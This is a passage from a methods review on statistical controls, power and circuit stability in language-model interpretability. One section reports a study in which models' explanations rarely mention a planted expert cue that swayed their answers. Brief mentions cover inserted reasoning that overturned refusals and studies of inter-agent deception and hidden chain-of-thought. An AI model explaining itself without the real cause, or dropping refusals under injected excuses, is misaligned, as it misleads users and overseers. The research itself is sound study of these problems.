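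This control takes some care to apply to circuits. An untrained GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task, so its average logit difference should be close to zero on both clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness score divides by the gap between those two averages, so it would be unstable or meaningless. Researchers could compare unnormalised effects instead, or use a milder null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, including randomising a single block, rotating the activations at one layer, and using a checkpoint from partway through training. These nulls test slightly different things, so researchers have to report which one they used.

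Méloux and colleagues call comparison with an untrained network a low bar and think the field has a deeper problem that no null control can solve. A trained model may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, so incompatible circuits may explain it equally well, and all of them could pass that comparison. Choosing between them takes more targeted interventions. Where the evidence doesn't settle the choice, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every circuit that fits.

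Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and probes of limited capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their reply to the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. Their point seems right, but it supports giving each method a suitable null more than it supports adopting the general statistical framework they propose. They exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses and doesn't test them.

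### A cue and its scrambled twin

A trained network can also produce misleading results, because many of its components matter for reasons unrelated to the claim. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this problem in language models that explain their own answers. The model produces its explanation in a separate computation after it has answered. That computation might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might build a plausible story from the answer alone.

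To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh therefore added a cue to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, a sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 0.4% of explanations, Qwen3-1.7B in 1.8% and Qwen3-8B in 6.4%.

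An explanation can depend on the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for three common kinds of evidence that a model uses a variable, and gave each its own control. The experiments compared the original cue with one that named a different wrong option, and kept the answer the model had to explain the same.

*Attribution* looks for a few components that carry most of an effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers. The result for the explanation was much weaker and failed the test. The ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on another, below the required 2.0, and the effect was too small relative to its spread. Under the framework, the random components should also be matched on general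 importance, which is a harder control, but this baseline apparently matched only layer and kind.

*Transport* copies activations from the computation of the answer into the computation of the explanation. In a development run with 40 questions, this moved the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of swapping the cue itself. But activations from a run with the other cue moved them by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the cue had named. Eftekharizadeh traced the problem to misaligned text, which had caused activations from the cue's words to be copied onto words in the question. After a correction, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. In another check, activations from a run whose cue named a non-existent option had an effect ten times as large as the real one.

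*Recoverability* means that a researcher can read the variable from the activations. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activation for question *i* under a cue naming option *c* as

h = αᵢ + β_c + noise,

where α depends on the question and β on the named option. Subtracting two runs of the same question cancels α and leaves the difference between two values of β. This difference gives a direction in the activations for each pair of options. Directions fitted on four-fifths of the questions predicted the activation differences in the remaining fifth with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

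Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations along these directions. One edit erased the component along the direction, and the other replaced it with its value under the other cue. If the explanation depends on the cue through this direction, the edits should change the explanation.

Eftekharizadeh used two null controls. The simpler was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. For the stricter one, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each question and fitted a new direction to the same activations. The fitting procedure, layer and edits were the same as for the original direction, but the scrambled labels no longer indicated which option the cue named.

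In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction had an R² of 0.95, and erasing it had the largest effect that Eftekharizadeh measured with this method. The effect clearly exceeded that of the random direction in all three repetitions, but the scrambled twin reproduced 61% to 76% of it. The result therefore failed the specificity test, which required the twin's share to be below 50% even at the upper end of its confidence interval. A researcher who used only the random direction as a control could have reported that the explanation depends on the cue.

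The other two models failed for different reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B, editing the direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement edit had a statistically detectable effect, but it was about 0.01% as large as the effect of swapping the cue.

The result for Llama-3.2-3B is a good reason to use scrambled twins, but it comes from a weak signal. The largest effect was only 0.28% of the effect of swapping the cue, and a twin might reproduce a much smaller share of a strong effect. The twin may also be a stricter control than intended, because its direction is still a combination of the real differences between cues, so erasing it may remove some information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together in the data, and describes the twin as a stress test that does not isolate the cue's identity.

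### Auditing the size of the edits

Two edits at the same layer can differ greatly in size, even when both use directions of length 1. If an activation has a value of 3 along one direction and 1 along another, erasing the first changes the activation three times as much as erasing the second. The larger edit may do more damage simply because it is larger.

Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each edit changed the activations. For the main result in Llama-3.2-3B, the twin's edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so edit size doesn't explain the twin's strong effect. The random direction's edits were about 1.9 times as large as the real ones, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

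The audit mattered most for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later under the same rules. The cue moved its answers by only 29.7 percentage points, yet the direction's R² was 0.94, almost the same as in the larger Llama model. A researcher could therefore read the cue about equally well from both models, although it influenced the smaller one much less.

This model met the criterion for the replacement edit in all three repetitions and against both nulls, but not for the erasing edit. The replacement result may only reflect the size of the edits, because the real ones were roughly three times as large as the scrambled twin's and twelve times as large as the random direction's.

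Another weakness of the design is that changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, so the model could be responding to the disagreement rather than to the option named. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass alongside both alternative explanations and left the criterion unchanged. This is more useful to a reader than tightening the criterion afterwards to remove the awkward result.

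### What a failed control means

When a finding fails its control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion that the claim is "not established". The failure applies only to one kind of edit, at one place and strength, judged by one measure. The explanation could still depend on the cue through other components, another direction at the same layer, or an encoding that no single direction captures.

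The IOI circuit shows why this caution is necessary. When Wang and colleagues knocked out its Name Mover Heads, backup heads compensated, which hid most of the Name Mover Heads' contribution.

Together, the several failures in Eftekharizadeh's results show that attribution, transport and recoverability could all look favourable in this setting without supporting the claim, but they do not show that models explain themselves without using the real cause of their answers.

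A circuit that passes its null controls can support a causal claim, but the researcher still has to show that the edits were of comparable size and that the comparison changed only the variable named in the claim.

To claim that an effect is absent, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher chooses a margin within which an effect would be negligible, then checks that the whole confidence interval falls inside it. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment will often produce one.

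### Size-matched nulls in an image model

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used both an equivalence test and nulls matched to the size of the edit from the start. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that mix attention with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence while updating an internal state. Researchers often judge a block's importance by how much accuracy drops when they ablate it. Kousar and Zia asked how much of that drop comes from removing the block's computation, and how much any disturbance of the same size in the same place would cause.

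Mean ablation replaces a block's output *x* with its average output x̄, which is the same as adding the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x. The null control added the same perturbation with its channels, the individual numbers that make it up, in a shuffled order. The shuffled perturbation has the same size and enters at the same point, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The *content effect* is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation. A positive value means the real ablation lowered accuracy more than the null did.

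In MambaVision-T, the smallest model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, so it would rank as the most important in a standard analysis. But the shuffled perturbation lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. The network is sensitive to perturbation at that point, so the ablation score doesn't show that the block's own computation is important.

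Across all 12 blocks, the average content effect was −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to 0.016), well inside the ±0.10 margin that Kousar and Zia had set after a pilot. A second null, which kept all channels in place but flipped the signs of some, gave almost the same result.

A null that always matched the real ablation would be useless, so the test was also run on two image models that use only attention. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their nulls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the test can detect content when it matters.

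The comparison is less striking because single-block damage is small in MambaVision. The average loss was 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, against 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia also calculated the typical content effect relative to the typical damage, where 0 means that the nulls reproduce all of the damage. This ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T on this measure, so its near-zero average doesn't mean that its blocks compute nothing useful.

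Kousar and Zia found that ablating all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T together reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the blocks' separate effects. Shuffling each block's perturbation independently reduced performance by only 4.2 points.

However, that null was too weak, because the real perturbations partly point in the same direction and add up, and independent shuffles destroy this alignment. Kousar and Zia also ran an aligned null, which used the same shuffle for all the blocks in each stage of the network, and the damage rose to 7.8 points. The real ablation still did far more damage, so the blocks as a group do carry content that single ablations miss. But for most of the pairs they checked, the aligned null reproduced nearly all of the extra damage from removing both blocks.

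The study covers one family of models, and its null control matches the real edit's size and location but not its direction. If later layers happen to be especially sensitive to that direction, their sensitivity counts as an effect of the edit's content.

Kousar and Zia suggest that automated circuit searches compare each component's ablation effect with a size-matched null before deciding whether to keep it. For the IOI circuit, a researcher could shuffle the perturbation to each head's output and check whether the real ablation lowers the logit difference more than the shuffled one does. This would be a stricter test of each head than comparing the whole circuit with random circuits.

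## How many prompts and null draws a claim needs

If a researcher ablates a head on 25 prompts and finds no significant change in the logit difference, the head may do nothing, or 25 prompts may be too few to detect its effect. *Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. The *minimum detectable effect* (MDE) is the smallest effect the experiment would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

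For an average over *n* independent prompts and a two-sided test at the 5% level,

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD / √n,

where SD is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose the SD is 0.5. With 25 prompts the MDE is 0.28, and the experiment would miss a head with a true effect of 0.2 about half the time. With 2,500 prompts the MDE is 0.028. Both experiments could end in the sentence "we found no effect", and a reader needs the MDE to know how much that sentence rules out.

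Repeating the same prompts rarely helps, because patching with a fixed pair of prompts gives the same number every time. The researcher needs new prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which sampling more answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 13.2% to 7.5%, but that worked because the model's sampled answers varied.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts built from one template tend to behave alike. If 400 prompts come from 20 templates and the effects within a template have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 138 independent prompts. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had a similar problem, with only 12 clusters of data. It used simulations of the whole analysis to find the minimum detectable effect, because the standard formulas would have overstated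 the study's power.

### Calibrating the measurement

More prompts do not fix a faulty measurement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents six measurement failures from one research programme on refusal and moral judgment in language models, each of which produced a believable number. The paper proposes a ladder of four readings on the same scale: a floor with no signal; a null matched to the model's activations; the measurement itself; and a positive control, something the researcher already knows is present. If the positive control does not score above the null, a low measurement cannot show that anything is absent.

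In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction's length falls inside a three-dimensional "moral subspace" at the last token before the model's reply. Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47 when each was left out of the fit in turn. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557, so the test could not be used to distinguish a moral direction from a random one. The activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and a random direction in 15 dimensions has about √(3/15) ≈ 0.45 of its length inside any three of them. Without the comparisons to known moral directions and random directions, a low score for the refusal direction would have looked like evidence that refusal has nothing to do with moral content.

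Reblitz-Richardson's second safeguard is to compute the minimum detectable effect for each feasible sample size before a run, using the variation in saved data. If no feasible sample would settle the question, the run is pointless. In Llama-3.1-8B, a patch that changed the content of a request had erratic effects on refusal. Repeating the experiment with more requests would not have settled the question, because the saved data gave an interval of −2.3 to 4.9 for the ratio of interest and no feasible sample would have narrowed it enough. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of these requests, so its refusal rate had little room to change. The same patch had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgments, which showed that the patch worked.

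Two verdicts changed after closer checks. In the first case, Reblitz-Richardson compared a full patch with one restricted to the moral subspace, using 11 pairs of requests. Only the full patch had an effect above its minimum detectable effect (MDE), which suggested that refusal depends on features outside the subspace. But two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of a detection threshold. With 23 pairs, the full patch changed refusal by 0.083 and the restricted patch by 0.028, both above the MDE of 0.024. The new verdict was only that the restricted patch transfers less of the effect.

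The other case concerned GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Inserting reasoning that excused a harmful request overturned none of seven refusals, which seemed to show that the model could not reverse its decision. But with zero out of seven, the true rate could be as high as 43% by the paper's rule of thumb, or 35% by an exact calculation. The model also refused these requests so reliably that weak excuses had little chance of working. When Reblitz-Richardson tried increasingly strong excuses, the strongest overturned six out of ten refusals, and five out of ten in a replication.

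These cases are a good argument for calibration, but they come from one author and one programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. Nobody knows how many faults the checks missed. An error in the abstract of Reblitz-Richardson's own earlier paper was found in a fresh rereading after publication, not through the protocol.

### Prompts for comparing two edges

A circuit search that keeps the strongest edges has to separate edges with similar scores near the cut-off. Suppose the mean scores of two edges differ by 10%, and the researcher scores each edge on its own set of prompts. For 80% power at the 5% level, each edge needs

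n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)².

If the standard deviation is half the mean, it is five times the difference, and *n* is about 390. If the standard deviation equals the mean, *n* is about 1,570. Méloux and colleagues measured a standard deviation of roughly half the mean for exact patching in GPT-2 small. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which compares circuit-discovery methods, gave each method 100 prompts per task and random seed. By the same formula, 100 prompts per edge are enough to distinguish two means only if they differ by at least about 20%, or about 40% at the higher level of variation.

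If the researcher scores both edges on the same prompts, they can subtract one score from the other on each prompt. The required number of prompts is then (1 − *ρ*) times the number above, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two edges' scores.

| Correlation between the edges' scores | Prompts if SD is half the mean | Prompts if SD equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 590 | 2,350 |
| 0 | 390 | 1,570 |
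| 0.5 | 200 | 780 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 310 |

Even at zero correlation, sharing prompts halves the total number needed, because each prompt is used for both edges. Asiaee also recommends this paired design for comparing whole circuits. Pairing usually helps, but two edges that substitute for each other, such as a main route and its backup, could be negatively correlated. The researcher would then need more prompts. A small pilot would show whether the correlation is negative.

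EAP needs about four times as many prompts as exact patching in this example, but it takes only about 4,700 passes through GPT-2 small, compared with 25 million for exact patching. The extra prompts make the average EAP score more precise but don't bring it closer to the exact patching effect.

Claims about a whole circuit can need fewer prompts. Asiaee copied the clean activations of several IOI circuits into corrupted runs and measured how much of the behaviour returned, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A 13-head circuit averaged 0.972, and 102 prompts were enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that its true average is at least 0.90. Certifying at least 0.95 took 357 prompts. A 7-head circuit needed 1,545 prompts to certify 0.95 because its measured average, 0.959, was only 0.009 above that threshold.

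Asiaee's intervals adapt to how much the scores vary, and they remain valid if the researcher checks after every prompt and stops as soon as the circuit passes the threshold. Stopping an ordinary 5% test this way would produce false positives more than 5% of the time. A simpler method that ignores the variation needed 1,875 prompts to certify the 13-head circuit at 0.90. Three of those heads alone also passed the 0.90 threshold, after 110 prompts, so passing it is little evidence that the other ten belong in the circuit.

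### Null draws for every edge

Null controls can take much more compute. The smallest p-value that *B* null draws can give is 1/(*B* + 1), so 100 draws can reach 0.0099, which is low enough for one claim at the 5% level.

A researcher who tests every edge of GPT-2 small makes 32,491 claims. If no edge had any effect, about 1,625 would still pass at the 5% level by chance, five times as many as a circuit with 1% of the edges contains. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000015. The researcher then needs

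1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/32,491, so B ≥ 649,819.

Even with that many draws, an edge passes only if it beats all of them.

All edges can share the same draws, since each draw can score every edge, but running that many draws is still impractical with slow methods. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that EAP took under 10 seconds to score the edges of GPT-2 Large on one IOI prompt, while ACDC, a search that patches edges one at a time, took about five hours. At those speeds, 649,819 draws on one processor would take up to 75 days with EAP and about 370 years with ACDC. GPT-2 small is faster, but a real search uses many prompts, which adds time.

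The alternative that takes the least compute is to test the circuit as a whole. This is a single claim, so it needs at least 19 null draws, and a few hundred are comfortable. The result would show that the circuit beats the null, but not which of its edges contribute.

The researcher can keep the claims about individual edges by recording only the largest edge score from each null draw. An edge passes if its score exceeds 95% of these maxima, and a few hundred draws are enough to keep the chance of any false positive near 5%. The researcher first has to put the edge scores on a common scale, or a few edges with naturally large scores will determine the threshold for all the others.

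A third option is to control the *false discovery rate*, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most *k* × 0.05/*m*. The first *k* edges pass. If 325 edges, or 1% of the total, have scores far outside the null distribution, the threshold is 0.0005 and 1,999 draws are enough. On average, up to 16 of the 325 edges could be false, which seems acceptable for a circuit diagram but not for a claim that depends on one particular edge. The method's standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, and tests of edges that share components may meet neither condition.

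Correcting for many tests also raises the MDE. With a Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 edges, a researcher needs about four times as many prompts to detect the same effect. After correction, some of the narrowest comparisons in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, could not reliably detect effects below 40 percentage points, while the pooled comparisons could detect effects of 2 to 3 points. Methods designed for circuits may do better, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists multiple-testing frameworks for circuit validation as something statisticians have yet to develop.

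### Showing that a component does not matter

A low MDE makes a null result informative, but a claim that a component does not matter still needs an equivalence test, like the one in the MambaVision study. The usual form is *two one-sided tests* (TOST). For a margin *δ*, one test rejects effects of −*δ* or below and the other rejects effects of *δ* or above, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*δ* and *δ*.

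The choice of margin can determine whether two designs count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs and found five equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, but all ten at 0.03. As a check, the study included a design known to perform differently, with an interval from −0.041 to −0.025. That design failed the test at 0.03 but would have counted as equivalent at 0.05, the widest margin in the study.

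*Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) derived its margin from an earlier measurement and registered it before the run, so that the margin was not chosen for convenience. A circuit researcher could do the same. Wang and colleagues kept some heads in the IOI circuit whose effect was only 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.036. A claim that another head does not matter should use a margin no wider than that, because otherwise the excluded head could have a larger effect than an included one. With an SD of 0.5, the researcher would need about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, even if the head's true effect were zero.

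A researcher with no good basis for choosing a margin can report the tightest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. That margin is roughly the size of the observed effect plus 1.645 standard errors. In the 25-prompt experiment at the start of this section, an observed effect of 0.02 would support only the claim that the true effect is smaller than about 0.18.

Multiple-testing corrections can hide an effect in a negative control. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models with Linguistic, Behavioral, and Mechanistic Indicators* (2026), seven of 16 results were significant before correction and six afterwards, and the one that lost significance was a negative control. The paper notes that losing significance does not establish equivalence to zero. Even a passed equivalence test applies only to the ablation used, since backup heads can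 mask a component's role.

### Power in reporting standards

The standards proposed for interpretability mostly leave the sample size to the author. Lin and Liu ask authors to state their assumptions, but not which effects they could detect. Lan and colleagues' example practices cover ablation settings, thresholds, datasets, code and randomisation tests. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples but set no minimum number of prompts, and resampling 50 prompts 100 times adds no new prompts. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* lists the minimum evidence for its middle grade as necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and a reliability of 0.7. It does not mention statistical power.

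Bugaud derives sample-size guidelines for each stage of the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline and offers the framework as a checklist for interpretability papers, though the framework covers claims about populations of models. Reblitz-Richardson's checklist requires a minimum detectable effect (MDE) for every claim of absence but sets no upper limit on the MDE.

Such a requirement would not be unusual. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for a power analysis or another justification of the sample size, the detectable effects and the handling of multiple comparisons. In interpretability, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a calculation, made before the main experiment, that at least 86 units per model were needed to detect a 10-point difference in how interpretable people found them.

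A fixed minimum number of prompts would be a poor rule for circuits because researchers can generate thousands of IOI sentences from templates, and with enough of them even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Under a workable requirement, researchers would report the smallest effect that matters and why they chose it, the SD and its source, the number of independent prompts or templates, the resulting MDE, the number of tests and the correction used, and the number of null draws. For a claim of absence, they would also report the equivalence margin.

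An author can report most of this in a sentence or two. With an SD of 0.5, for example, the author could write that 400 independent prompts give 80% power to detect a change of 0.07 in the logit difference for one head, or 0.10 after a Bonferroni correction for all 26. If smaller effects would still matter, the author should also say what happens then. In 2023, the psychologist Zoltan Dienes reviewed *Understanding oscillatory correlates of pain expectation* (2023), a neuroscience study with 40 participants, for PCI Registered Reports. He asked for the detectable effect of every planned test. Where a smaller effect would still be interesting, he wanted the authors to state in advance that a non-significant result would not count against the theory.

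## Stability when the prompts are resampled

A researcher can find out how much of a circuit depends on the particular prompts by changing the prompts and searching again. A power calculation can't show this, because it covers only how precisely a set of prompts measures one edge, and a circuit is a selection from thousands of edges.

Few researchers have a hundred fresh datasets, so Méloux and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which builds new datasets from the original one.

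### Running the bootstrap

1. From the original *n* pairs of prompts, draw *n* pairs at random with replacement. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Run the whole discovery pipeline on the new dataset with the same settings: score the edges, apply the cut-off and prune edges that no longer connect to the rest.
3. Repeat both steps until there are 100 circuits.
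4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. With 100 circuits there are 4,950 pairs.
5. Report the mean and spread of these values, along with the size of the circuits and their error.

Méloux and colleagues define *circuit error* as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. They express spread as a *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

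If the researcher chose the cut-off by looking at the results, that choice belongs in step 2 as well. Otherwise the bootstrap will make the circuit look more stable than the procedure that found it is.

With EAP or EAP-IG, testing 100 resampled datasets can take much less compute than 100 searches. Each edge's score is an average over prompts, so the researcher can save every edge's score on each prompt once and recompute the averages for each resampled dataset. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, this requires storing about 32 million numbers. A search like ACDC needs 100 full runs because each decision depends on earlier ones.

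Each circuit appears in 99 of the 4,950 overlap values, so the values are not independent, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be far too small. A single pair of circuits is also too little evidence of stability. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a random pair of circuits from the same band of inputs overlapped more than a random pair from different bands only 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

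The bootstrap also inherits the limits of the original prompts. If those prompts come from 20 templates, nearly every resampled dataset will contain all 20, so the result applies only to those templates. Drawing whole templates instead of single prompts would test a broader claim.

### Results for three models

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model reads "The worker" or "The workers" and must continue with a matching verb. The search began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more, up to 2,000, until the selected edges contained a path from the input to the output.

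Edge scores vary so much from prompt to prompt that averaging over 100 independent prompts would still leave a standard error of about 5% of an edge's mean score for exact patching, and often more than 10% for EAP. EAP's scores had a smaller standard deviation than the exact ones, but their mean was smaller by a larger factor, so the relative error was higher.

The researchers bootstrapped the original dataset, generated new datasets for the same task, and paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 on paraphrases. For two circuits of 200 edges each, 0.561 means about 144 shared edges and 0.799 means about 178. The overlap also varied more under the bootstrap, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.335, compared with about 0.13 for the other two methods.

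These averages hide large differences between models and tasks:

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
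| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

GPT-2 small had the most stable circuits and the lowest errors, while the two Llama models showed no systematic difference from each other. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuit discovery may be less reliable in larger models, but one small model and two versions of a larger one are limited evidence for that.

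The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is less impressive than it looks because, with the standard settings, its circuit had only one edge, which must run directly from the input to the output. Excluding this circuit lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50.

The other circuits were small too. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had 20 edges, or 0.06% of the total, whereas Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. Several of the Llama circuits were also too poor to publish, because they disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of the prompts. The greater-than results are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model about 80% of the time and still had bootstrap overlaps of only 0.42 and 0.33.

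### Why bootstrap circuits overlap less than paraphrase circuits

The published averages of 0.561 for the bootstrap and 0.799 for paraphrases cover different sets of tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which are only two words long. Across the five combinations of model and task that went through all three tests, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The gap between the bootstrap and paraphrases is therefore larger than in the published averages.

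One explanation is that paraphrasing changes the data less. A paraphrased dataset should keep the content of each original prompt and count it once. A bootstrap dataset drops more than a third of the prompts and counts others two or three times. Suppose an edge's score on a prompt has three parts:

score = edge's average + effect of the content + effect of the wording.

Paraphrasing changes only a prompt's wording, while bootstrap resampling changes how much each prompt's content and wording count toward the average score. If the names in a sentence affect the score more than the phrasing does, the average will vary more across bootstrap samples than across paraphrases, and the circuits found will overlap less.

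This doesn't explain why the bootstrap also gave lower overlap than new datasets, which change the content completely. An average over *n* bootstrap draws varies about as much as an average over *n* new prompts, so statisticians use the bootstrap as a substitute for new data. Choosing the top edges could make the two overlaps differ somewhat, but the gap between 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets is large. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap overlap to EAP-IG's sensitivity to sampling, but the new datasets are also samples, so that sensitivity should lower their overlap too.

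The errors suggest that the bootstrap and new-dataset tests used different kinds of data. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's error was 0.65 on the original dataset, 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets. The other two models followed the same pattern on IOI. The study used both a ready-made IOI dataset and a program that generates IOI sentences. The bootstrap probably resampled the ready-made dataset, while the new datasets probably came from the program. The paraphrase errors are also close to those on new datasets. The datasets may also have differed in size, which the study does not report.

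The comparison therefore doesn't show that the bootstrap is a harsher test in general, or that bootstrapping makes circuits less faithful. Bootstrapping one of the generated datasets would help settle this.

Circuits can depend on a prompt's wording even when they overlap heavily between paraphrases. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups by prompt template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits from single prompts are noisy, but noise alone wouldn't group them by template.

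Both results can be true if the paraphrased datasets contain similar mixtures of templates, because the averages then mix the same circuits in similar proportions. A researcher can check this by finding a circuit for each template and reporting how much the circuits overlap. Wu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. That would limit claims about IOI in general, but not necessarily claims about a stated set of templates.

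### Changing the settings and adding noise

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. They ran seven combinations of scoring method, aggregation method and ablation type, then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the lowest overlap on greater-than was 0.086, between a circuit of 10 edges and the median circuit of 28, which shared three. The smaller circuit came from taking the median of the edge scores and patching from corrupted prompts, while the median circuit came from summing the scores and using mean ablation. On IOI the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that shared one. But the errors within each pair were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19 on greater-than and 0.69 for both circuits on IOI. The error alone would have given a researcher little reason to prefer one circuit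 to the other. This problem grows when analysts vary more choices at once.

Some of the low overlap reflects differences in size. A 10-edge circuit that lay entirely inside a 28-edge one would still have a Jaccard index of only 0.36. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, where one setting produced a circuit of 448 edges and the median circuit had seven. The index was 0.016, which is 7/448, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one.

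*Containment*, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one, distinguishes circuits that differ mainly in size from circuits that use different edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports containment and the Jaccard index for circuits from different random seeds. On IOI, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93, so the circuits differed mostly in size.

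In another test, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with fixed random noise added to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. They varied the noise's amplitude from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally raised the error and lowered the overlap, but above an amplitude of 0.5 the circuits became more stable while performing poorly.

At an amplitude of about 0.2, the overlap and error varied most relative to their averages, while the average error was still fairly low. The researchers suggest this amplitude as a starting point for stress tests on GPT-2 small. It would need recalibrating for another model because the effect of a given amplitude depends on how large the model's embeddings are.

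### Noise in the estimate and redundancy in the model

Low overlap could mean that the researcher has too few prompts, or that the model has several ways of doing the task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) compared circuits found in image classifiers for the same class of image but on different samples. The circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8, sharing a core of edges and differing in the rest. The paper treats this as evidence that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Méloux and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-2 small, where overlap values fell into several clusters, as they would if each search found one of a few distinct circuits.

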